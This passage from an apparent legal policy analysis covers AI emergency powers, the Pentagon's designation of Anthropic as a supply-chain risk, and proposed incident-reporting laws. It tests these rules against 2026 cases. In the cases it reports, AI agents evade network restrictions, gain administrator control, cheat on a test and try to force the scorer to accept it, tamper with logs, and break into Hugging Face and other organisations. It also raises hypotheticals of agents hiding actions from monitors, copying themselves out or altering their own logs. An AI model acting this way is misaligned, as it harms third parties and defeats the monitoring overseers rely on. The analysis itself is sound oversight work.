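Lieu's complaint about the missing options is weaker. The June 26 letter was a graduated measure that restored one model to some customers but not others. As Tom's Hardware notes, the original order barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut out everyone else to comply. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

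A more basic problem with export law is that it depends on who receives a model. If Fable was dangerous because its safeguards failed, it was also dangerous when used by an American criminal, and a licence requirement for foreigners would not have stopped him. The requirement also would not have stopped an agent from escaping Anthropic's servers. The order may have restricted Anthropic's internal work more than an ordinary ban on sales would have, because it kept the company's foreign engineers away from the models for two weeks.

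### The supply-chain designation

A separate dispute with the Pentagon shows how judges treat a security finding against an AI developer. The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

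Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a risky supplier under two statutes that let the department exclude such suppliers from certain purchases. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

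| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

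In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but found that it had offered very little reasoning to which she could defer. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government later dropped the claim.

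Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth signed a statement saying they were not, but Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives he had considered. She also compared the finding with officials' later actions. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By April, other officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had also denied it a fair process.

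The appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the other designation, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into Claude, so a weapons system that relied on the model might "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it. He also cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. He rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

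### What divided the judges

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. Section 4713 refers to a "person", while the other statute refers to an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company because it insists on a contract term. The appeals court also held that section 4713 does not require malicious intent, so Hegseth had less to prove. Anyone drafting an AI trigger faces the same choice between narrow and broad wording. A condition that covers only hostile conduct would exclude most accidents, while one that covers any interference with a system could include a developer's own safeguards.

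The judges also disagreed about the evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government no longer claimed that the company could manipulate an installed model. The evidence in the California case was that Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software; Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The majority's concern was reasonable for a buyer, since no test can show how a model will respond to every order in a war, but it better justifies choosing another supplier than declaring Anthropic a security risk.

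Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* uses two earlier U.S. Supreme Court decisions to frame the dispute. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the justices deferred to the president's security reasons for restricting travel from several countries, despite his public statements about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), they rejected an official's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the record showed that he had invented it. Lin's decision resembles the census case, while Katsas's resembles the travel case. A developer challenging an emergency order as a pretext would therefore need documents showing that officials didn't believe their own finding, since a hostile post by the president wouldn't be enough. Lin had such documents because the government had to produce its record.

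The Washington ruling matters more for emergency powers because challenges under both the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would go to the same appeals court. That court refused to suspend the designation in April. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government could make much the same argument about a model it had suspended.

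The appeals court took more than six months to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. At that pace, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to renew a 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act twice before a ruling. But courts can act faster. Lin blocked the government's measures within about three weeks.

In this case, however, the government was acting as a customer, and customers can normally refuse to buy. Judges may defer less when an official stops a company from selling to anyone. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. The section 4713 designation stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying.

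### How existing powers weaken a trigger

A strict trigger protects developers only if officials can't get the same result by an easier route. If the AI Kill Switch Act had been law in June 2026, Lutnick could still have sent his letter, because the Act would add a new power without limiting existing powers.

The FRONTIER Act's restriction on other officials might not have stopped him either, because he cited the risk from foreign military intelligence, not an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could instead base the restriction on an order's effect, for example by requiring any official who makes a company withdraw a model from general use to meet the emergency trigger, whatever law the official relies on. That rule would need exceptions. Otherwise, a sanctions order against a single foreign customer might have to meet the trigger if the company responded by withdrawing the model from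 everyone, as Anthropic did.

An existing power can also give officials leverage over companies without being invoked. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. When asked in July what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. On 26 June, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but a request is difficult to refuse when it comes from officials who have just taken a competitor's best models offline. A company that agrees also gets no written finding to challenge.

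Where the law allows emergency powers only as a last resort, as Canada's does, existing powers can also make an emergency order harder to justify. A European government could easily explain why Article 93 was not enough if the danger came from a training run, but it would find this much harder if the model was already on sale.

### China's four levels of severity

The triggers in the British and American proposals are all either met or not met, whereas China grades emergencies by level. Its Emergency Response Law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health incidents into four levels, and higher levels call for a larger response from more senior officials. The law also sets four warning levels, from blue to red, for some events that have not happened yet.

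China has begun to apply this approach to AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They are for the companies that provide the services and do not themselves give officials the power to shut a model down.

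A legislature could turn the idea into a trigger by attaching different measures to each level. For example, hiding a minor action from an agent's monitor would be a level-four incident, which the developer would only have to report. If an agent entered another company's servers, that would be level two, and the minister could suspend the agent. She could close a data centre only after a level-one incident, such as an attack that disables hospitals. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, even the hidden minor action could make every measure available. A court would also find it easier to check whether an incident belonged at level two than to decide whether an order was proportionate.

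People may not know how severe an incident is when it begins. If an agent copies itself to one outside server, the incident looks minor on the first day, but the agent may be impossible to stop by the time the incident reaches level one. Officials could act sooner if they graded expected harm, as China's coloured warnings do, but they would then have to defend a prediction.

Another option is to grade a model's abilities. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines," at which developers should strengthen safeguards, and "red lines," which can lead them to halt a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require frontier developers to adopt such policies, because China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Testing would then be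 routine, and officials would already have a model's results when they had to decide whether it posed an emergency.

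## Developers' incident reports as evidence

Officials cannot use an emergency power until someone tells the government that something is wrong, and with frontier AI the best-informed source is often the company that an order would restrict.

If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could show that an intruder got in, and doctors could describe the danger to patients, but neither could identify the model responsible. The developer could match the connection to an account, read the agent's instructions and rerun the model to see whether it repeats the attack. A minister using NC12 would therefore probably need the developer's help to show that an AI system contributed. If an agent escapes from a test but stays inside the developer's network, people outside the company may never hear of it.

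Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, asked whether a laboratory that found a dangerous new capability would tell the world, notify the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release. They proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (House Science Committee) would create a similar voluntary programme at NIST, the federal standards agency. Several other texts make reporting compulsory.

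### The reporting duties

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the law is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The three American federal texts are still bills. The House referred one of them, the FRONTIER Act, to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

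The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, deals only with reporting and would create no emergency power. Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 25 June, four weeks before he and Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers.

| Text | What the developer must report | To whom | How fast | Models in internal use | Near misses |
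|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, if someone is hurt; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows a greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Yes | No separate category |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a law modelled on California's | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes | No separate category |
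| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, under the code | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act, draft of 13 July 2026 | Any "covered incident", as in the emergency trigger | Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days | Unclear | No separate category; tests excluded |
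| FRONTIER Act, text of 22 July 2026 | Stolen, altered or improperly accessed weights; any loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception as in SB 53 | Under Secretary for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours, to the police, if life is in imminent danger | Yes | No separate category, but harmless escapes count |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, text of 23 June 2026 | Attempts to evade control; theft of weights and credible attempts at it; dangerous capabilities | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days; faster if serious harm is imminent or under way | Yes, if the Secretary covers the model | Yes, if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm |

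The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the usual way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same broad model as the California and New York laws, according to CSIS, but it also requires outside evaluation. An evaluator could notice an incident that the developer had missed or chosen not to report.

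How soon a developer must report an incident depends heavily on when the reporting period starts. In California it starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, and under the AI Kill Switch Act when the developer "becomes aware" of it. A company could argue that it was not aware of a loss of control until it had finished investigating. The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for delay because its 72 hours run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, even if no one has yet concluded that an incident occurred.

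A short deadline also makes the first report less reliable. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require further reports as more information becomes available, but the California provision reproduced by Counsel Stack says only that a developer "may" amend its report. A California official could therefore rely on an account that the developer already knows is wrong.

### Reportable incidents and emergencies

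If a statute defines a reportable incident more narrowly than an emergency, an emergency can exist without anyone having to report it.

The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this by using one definition for both, so the company must report every event that would let the Secretary issue an order. But a mistaken or self-serving reading of that definition then affects both reporting and orders. If a developer decides that an escape was part of "structured testing", it files nothing, and the Secretary may never get to review that decision. The shared definition also omits some events that a government would want to know about. For example, if people stole a copy of a model's weights, the theft alone would not be a covered incident.

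The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty arises when a "critical safety incident" has occurred, but the Secretary's power arises when a catastrophic risk is imminent. In the earlier example of a model that engineers expect to escape on 22 March, nothing has escaped on 1 March, so the developer might have nothing to report within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. A company that sent one at the end of February would not owe another until the end of May, more than two months after the expected escape.

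Outside verifiers would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary, which would close part of this gap, but only for the largest developers and only once a verifier has reached a conclusion. Congress could close more of it by adding one sentence requiring any developer that reasonably believes its model poses an imminent catastrophic risk to report it immediately.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of reportable incident don't require any harm to have occurred, and interprets the bill as requiring a report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment. The Secretary would therefore also learn of many events that don't justify an order. Those reports would be useful, because a series of small escapes may be the best evidence that a large one is coming.

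California defines a reportable loss of control much more narrowly than the FRONTIER Act does. An escape that hurts nobody would be reportable under the Act, but it doesn't count as a reportable loss of control in California. State officials can pass reports to the federal government, but they may not receive any about such escapes because developers don't have to report them as losses of control.

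The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to supplying the evidence a risk trigger needs, because it covers capabilities as well as events. A developer would have to report that its model could materially help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, even if nobody had used it that way. It would also have to report that a model had shown, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research, if the developer reasonably believed this could seriously affect public safety. The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders of reports of imminent or continuing danger within 48 hours, which would make it harder for a reluctant Secretary to ignore them.

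Its near-miss clause applies only if something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented the harm, such as luck or a user's lack of skill. If a firewall stopped an agent from leaving the network, the clause would not apply, although the agent's attempt might still be reportable as an effort to evade control. Excluding such cases makes some sense because a working safeguard is reassuring, but an official deciding whether to suspend a model would also want to know if the firewall had stopped forty such attempts that month.

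### What a report proves

Under a conclusive trigger, a developer's report is legally unnecessary. It also cannot help the developer dispute the emergency in court, even if the developer reports finding and deleting every escaped copy. A careful developer would therefore have good reason to say as little as possible.

Under a reasonable-grounds test, a single report could be enough to justify an emergency order. The developer understands the model better than anyone, and it has no obvious motive to invent a danger that could close its own business. This makes an alarming report from a developer more credible than the same claim from a competitor. But a report that a model escaped doesn't prove that a catastrophe may follow. The minister would need some basis for expecting one, either in the report or elsewhere. She would also have to consider the whole report, not just its worst paragraph.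 If the developer later corrected the report, she would have to reconsider the order.

When an incident is what triggers emergency powers, a developer's report of one may amount to an admission. A company that has just filed a report labeled "covered incident" under the AI Kill Switch Act will struggle to convince a court that no such incident occurred. It could still argue that it reported the event out of caution, and its lawyers would probably say so in every report.

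American rules on medical devices require a manufacturer to tell the Food and Drug Administration when its device may have contributed to a death, but the report is not necessarily an admission that it did. An AI statute could treat developers' incident reports the same way. The Secretary could still use the facts in a report, but would have to explain why they met the legal definition.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a developer's incident report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit, prosecution or administrative proceeding. Governments also could not use the information in the report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty. However, another clause preserves the use of the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety.

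An emergency order fits that exception well. It is less clear whether the Secretary could rely on the report at a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, because the developer would argue that the hearing was an administrative proceeding against it. The Secretary would probably win that argument, because the exception overrides the whole paragraph, including the ban on using reports as evidence. In any case, the protection covers only the report and material created solely to prepare it, so the original logs would remain available as evidence.

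Under Moran's two bills, the same company would have to send the Commerce Department a protected report within seven days of an escape and the Department of Homeland Security an unprotected one within fifteen. The U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act keeps reports out of public records but doesn't limit their use against the developer. If Congress passed both bills, it would need to decide which rule applied where they overlap.

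### When a danger "cannot be ruled out"

Developers sometimes report that, after testing, they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Such a report describes neither an incident nor a proven capability. Companies use this phrase because their safety policies often treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. Anthropic, for example, added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them.

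The weight of such a statement depends on how good the tests are. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a company's tests never clear a dangerous one. If the tests clear 60 of the 90 safe models, the company cannot rule out danger in the remaining 40, of which 10 are dangerous, so the statement implies a 25% chance of danger. If the tests clear only 10 of the safe models, 90 models remain in doubt and the statement implies about an 11% chance, barely above the 10% before testing.

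An official should therefore ask how often the company's tests do rule out danger. If they almost never do, the company's statement that it cannot rule out danger is stronger evidence about the tests than about the model. A 25% chance that a model has a very dangerous capability is serious, but the chance that the model will do something terrible is lower, and depends on who can use it and what safeguards surround it.

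Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer's statement that a danger "cannot be ruled out" could not trigger emergency powers on its own, because no incident has occurred. Under a reasonable-grounds test for a serious risk, the statement could support an order if the developer explained what it had tested and why the results were worrying. Under a conclusive trigger, the government could treat a danger that "cannot be ruled out" as one that exists.

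It isn't clear that a developer would have to report its doubts. The AI Incident Reporting Act requires a report when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. A company that saw a 25% chance that its model had the capability could say that it did not believe the model had it. Officials might then learn about the doubt only if the company chose to publish it, and a company that expected publication to bring a shutdown could design easier tests that let it rule the danger out.

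### Why a company might stay silent

The argument that emergency powers discourage reporting rests on five premises:

1. The government cannot issue a well-founded order without information about the model.
2. The developer usually has that information first, and sometimes nobody else has it.
3. Reporting an incident makes an order more likely.
4. The expected cost of an order exceeds the expected cost of staying silent.
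5. Developers act on that comparison.

If all five conditions hold, companies will report late, describe incidents narrowly or say nothing. The first three usually hold for incidents inside a company. They hold less strongly when an agent damages somebody else's computers, because the victim can report the damage.

The fourth depends on the size of the penalty, the expected cost of an order, and the chance of discovery. Suppose that reporting an incident brings a 20% chance of an order costing the developer $500 million, for an expected cost of $100 million. The AI Kill Switch Act allows a penalty of up to $2 million a day for failing to report, so a developer that unlawfully stayed silent for 60 days could owe $120 million if the government found out. If the penalty were the only consequence, staying silent would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 83%.

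But a government that uncovers a hidden incident is also more likely to issue an order. If discovery brings the same penalty and a 50% chance of the $500 million order, it costs the company $370 million on average. Reporting is then cheaper when the chance of discovery exceeds about 27%. Officials can therefore encourage reporting, even without raising the penalty, by being more lenient with companies that come forward than with companies they catch.

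The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Developers also worry about their reputations, their staff and the harm itself, and several disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026. But none of the proposed emergency powers was law at the time, so their openness is weak evidence of how they would behave if one were.

Cyberattacks offer some evidence of how often organisations fail to report incidents. In July 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked organisations' computers and demanded ransoms. For seven months agents could see who the victims were, and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, later said that only about 20% of them had reported the attack to law enforcement. Researchers can rarely measure this share because nobody normally has a complete list of unreported attacks. Hive's victims are an imperfect comparison for AI developers because many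 had no legal duty to report. However, they were victims of a crime and did not risk being shut down for reporting it, as an AI developer might.

A company can also under-report without lying. It can call a trial with real customers a test, describe an agent's unauthorised act as a software fault, or monitor its agents less closely to avoid discovering incidents. Vague definitions make all of this easier. Khan observes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

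### Penalties and protection for those who report

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. The FRONTIER Act sets the same maximum for each violation but treats each day as a separate violation, and the AI Incident Reporting Act allows up to $2 million a day. Even the highest of these penalties is small for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year, unless it fails to report an incident for months.

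Personal liability may deter executives more. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. The company's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The case also shows the limit of penalties, since the public learned of the breach only because Uber's new management disclosed it a year later.

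Rules against lying also need careful drafting. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act prohibits false statements in the transparency reports that developers publish with new models, but not in incident reports. The general federal law against lying to the government would probably cover incident reports if prosecutors could prove that the company knew its statements were false.

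ControlAI's draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill relies more on protecting those who report accidents. Its main offences carry sentences of up to life in prison, so an engineer who discovered that a training run had accidentally made a model much better at hacking would have a strong reason to hide it. Clause 23 would require the Home Secretary to make regulations so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting accidents. To qualify for protection, a developer would have to show that it had taken prescribed precautions.

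This would remove the fear of prison but not the fear of a shutdown under clause 29. A government could not sensibly promise to ignore a report of a dangerous model, but it could promise to consider the developer's own containment measures first and to choose the mildest order that would work. An honest company would then have something to gain from reporting early.

Aviation has tested a similar bargain. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

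In 1976 the US government set up a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

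Frontier AI developers would be harder to protect in this way. There are thousands of pilots but, by Khan's count, only about five frontier laboratories, so removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity. The aviation protections also exclude accidents and crimes, and they don't stop the regulator from grounding an aircraft. They work well for learning from near misses, but similar protections would do little to reduce an AI company's fear of an emergency order.

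### Evidence from other people

Employees can report incidents that their company won't disclose. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, but the new protections mainly cover staff who work on serious safety risks. An engineer who notices an escape while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public file a confidential report, but the bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention protecting employees who do so from dismissal.

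ControlAI's clause 24 would provide anonymous channels to the police or another law enforcement authority and make retaliation a crime. But an employee who reports an incident may have seen only part of it, so a tip is often better grounds for an inspection than for an order.

Cloud providers could also supply evidence. ControlAI's draft bill would require a company that supplies computing power to tell the government if it knew or suspected that a customer was using that power to commit an offence under the bill. The company could notice that a training run was unusually large, but would usually know little about the resulting model's behaviour.

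Outside investigators can learn much more. After a critical safety incident, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require a very large developer to obtain a new assessment from a licensed verifier. Under ControlAI's clause 25, inspectors could test a model and forbid the company to watch or record the tests, so that it could not train the model to pass them next time. But they could inspect only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences, or if the developer or supplier was already under monitoring duties. If the government did not know about an accident, it might have no reason to send them.

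The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but cannot punish anyone, and the parties in a damages case cannot use its reports as evidence. These limits make cooperation less risky. An AI investigator with similar limits could publish its findings and let a minister decide whether to issue an order, although developers would know that the minister could use the findings to make that decision.

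### Preserved logs

Investigators also need the records to survive. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the audio of the emergency. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a comparable weakness because it requires a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records only after the Secretary has issued an order. A company that normally deletes agents' logs after 14 days could lawfully report an incident on day 15, after the logs were gone. ControlAI's clause 27 would let the Home Secretary demand preservation earlier, but only once she knew what to ask for. A better rule would start the preservation duty automatically when the developer first has reason to suspect an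 incident.

An agent with enough access might also alter the logs of its own behaviour. Sending a copy to an outside custodian as events happen would make this much harder, though it would require more storage and pose some risk to customers' privacy. The developer should also keep the exact version of the model. A court can establish from logs what an agent did, which may be enough for an incident trigger. Under a risk trigger, the court would also want to know what the agent was likely to do next, and finding that out usually requires running the model again.

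## Four cases from 2026 tested against each trigger

Only one of the five triggers, Article 93 of the EU AI Act, is law. NC12, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act are proposals, and the conclusive declaration is the hypothetical clause adapted from Canada's War Measures Act. No court or official has applied any of the five triggers to these four cases. The results are therefore interpretations, and a lawyer for either side could contest most of them.

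In dating the cases, we assume that each proposal was in force throughout 2026 in its June or July wording, except that we use Article 93's real starting date of 2 August. We also assume that officials learned of each event when the developer actually disclosed it. The earliest date is the first day on which the facts met the trigger and an official could have known them. Until we discuss jurisdiction, we assume that the developer, the victim and the official are all in one country.

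### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Warning signs appeared two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in May on an internal service meant only for downloading software. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet despite restrictions, and an internal team noticed around the same time. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of the service. A security alert followed the next day, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

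The service crashed on 4 July. Responders found the intrusion, took the service offline and closed the route they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

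Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, after an alert on its own network, and told the public on 21 July.

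OpenAI's first statement, which Common Dreams quotes, called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" during internal testing and offered preliminary findings. Five weeks later, OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. An official relying on OpenAI's July statement would not have known about the events of May.

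Outside investigators confirmed part of this account. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined the attack itself, according to Mission Local.

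OpenAI set the period under investigation. Greenblatt gives it as 7 to 13 July, while the web edition by Wijk and colleagues gives a start date of 26 June. Neither period includes May, so the evidence for the earliest warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

**Conclusive declaration.** This trigger needs a signed declaration naming a model, and an order about that model. After 16 July a Secretary would have known that some AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not which model to suspend, so the earliest practical date for using the trigger is 21 July. Nothing in the breach suggests the risk of 100 deaths that the hypothetical clause refers to, but a court would still have had to accept the declaration.

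**NC12.** The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* first requires the compromise of a "relevant" system. Hugging Face's systems would qualify if the company counted as one of the digital services the bill protects, perhaps as a cloud provider.

The second requirement is that a widely available AI system contributed. The research model that did most of the damage does not count, because only a few OpenAI staff used it. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, repeated one of the break-ins and copied some private test data to a public page. If enough people in Britain had access to Sol by July, its contribution could meet the requirement. OpenAI would reply that the version under test, which ran with reduced safeguards, was a different system from the product.

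A court would not need to settle that, because the amendment also requires a catastrophic risk arising from the compromise. The theft of code and test data at a company that hosts AI models falls far short of large-scale disruption of essential services, so NC12 was not met on any date. The answer might have been different if the agents had altered software that hospitals or banks download from Hugging Face. Lord Clement-Jones's version would count the research model, but it would not have been met either, because it keeps the same definition of catastrophic risk.

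**AI Kill Switch Act.** OpenAI earns enough to qualify. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, so it probably used more than $100 million of computing power, although the bill may not cover a model that only staff use. The agents pursued a goal that nobody intended, which counts as loss of control. Their attempts to tamper with logs could also count as concealment if those logs fed a monitoring system and not just the scoring program. No public account puts the damage near $100 million, but the bill doesn't require damage for loss of control or concealment.

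The obstacle is the exclusion for structured testing. If that exclusion stops applying when agents leave the controlled environment, which is probably the better reading, the trigger was met and the Secretary could have acted on 21 July. But the U.S. House draft states the exclusion twice, once for all kinds of incident and again in the definition of loss of control, which makes this narrow reading harder to defend.

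The events of May happened in training, so they avoid this problem if training is not "structured testing". In that case, agents that defeated their internet restrictions on 26 May had arguably caused a covered incident 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. An OpenAI team noticed at about that time, so the bill's 15-day reporting period would have ended around 10 June. The report would probably have been the best chance that any of the five triggers offered to prevent the breach, but still not a very good one. An official who read in June that some agents had gone online to fetch missing files might have asked a few questions and done nothing more.

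**FRONTIER Act.** The bill expressly covers development and internal use, and the agents' conduct fits two of the causes of catastrophe it lists: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. The bill's threshold is harder to meet, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The U.S. House of Representatives text includes intangible property, so the loss of valuable data could count toward the $1 billion.

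The Secretary could point out that the agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. OpenAI could answer that the agents were after test answers, and that its commercial safeguards can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the research model was running without those safeguards. An order would have been arguable on 21 July, but not for long. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, and that two days later it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. It then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. By OpenAI's account, none of those models was running from that date, so the Secretary could no longer point to one as an imminent risk.

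**Article 93** did not cover the research model, because the model was never on the EU market. From 2 August, the European Commission could have made a request about Sol, but the evidence concerned a test version without the protections that customers get. Such evidence is a weak basis for calling a restriction or recall of the product "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would have needed an evaluation before requesting extra safeguards.

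### The three breaches Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, this happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic thus also admitted a fault in its own testing. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that Anthropic reviewed its tests after hearing about the Hugging Face incident, although it may have known about some of the breaches earlier.

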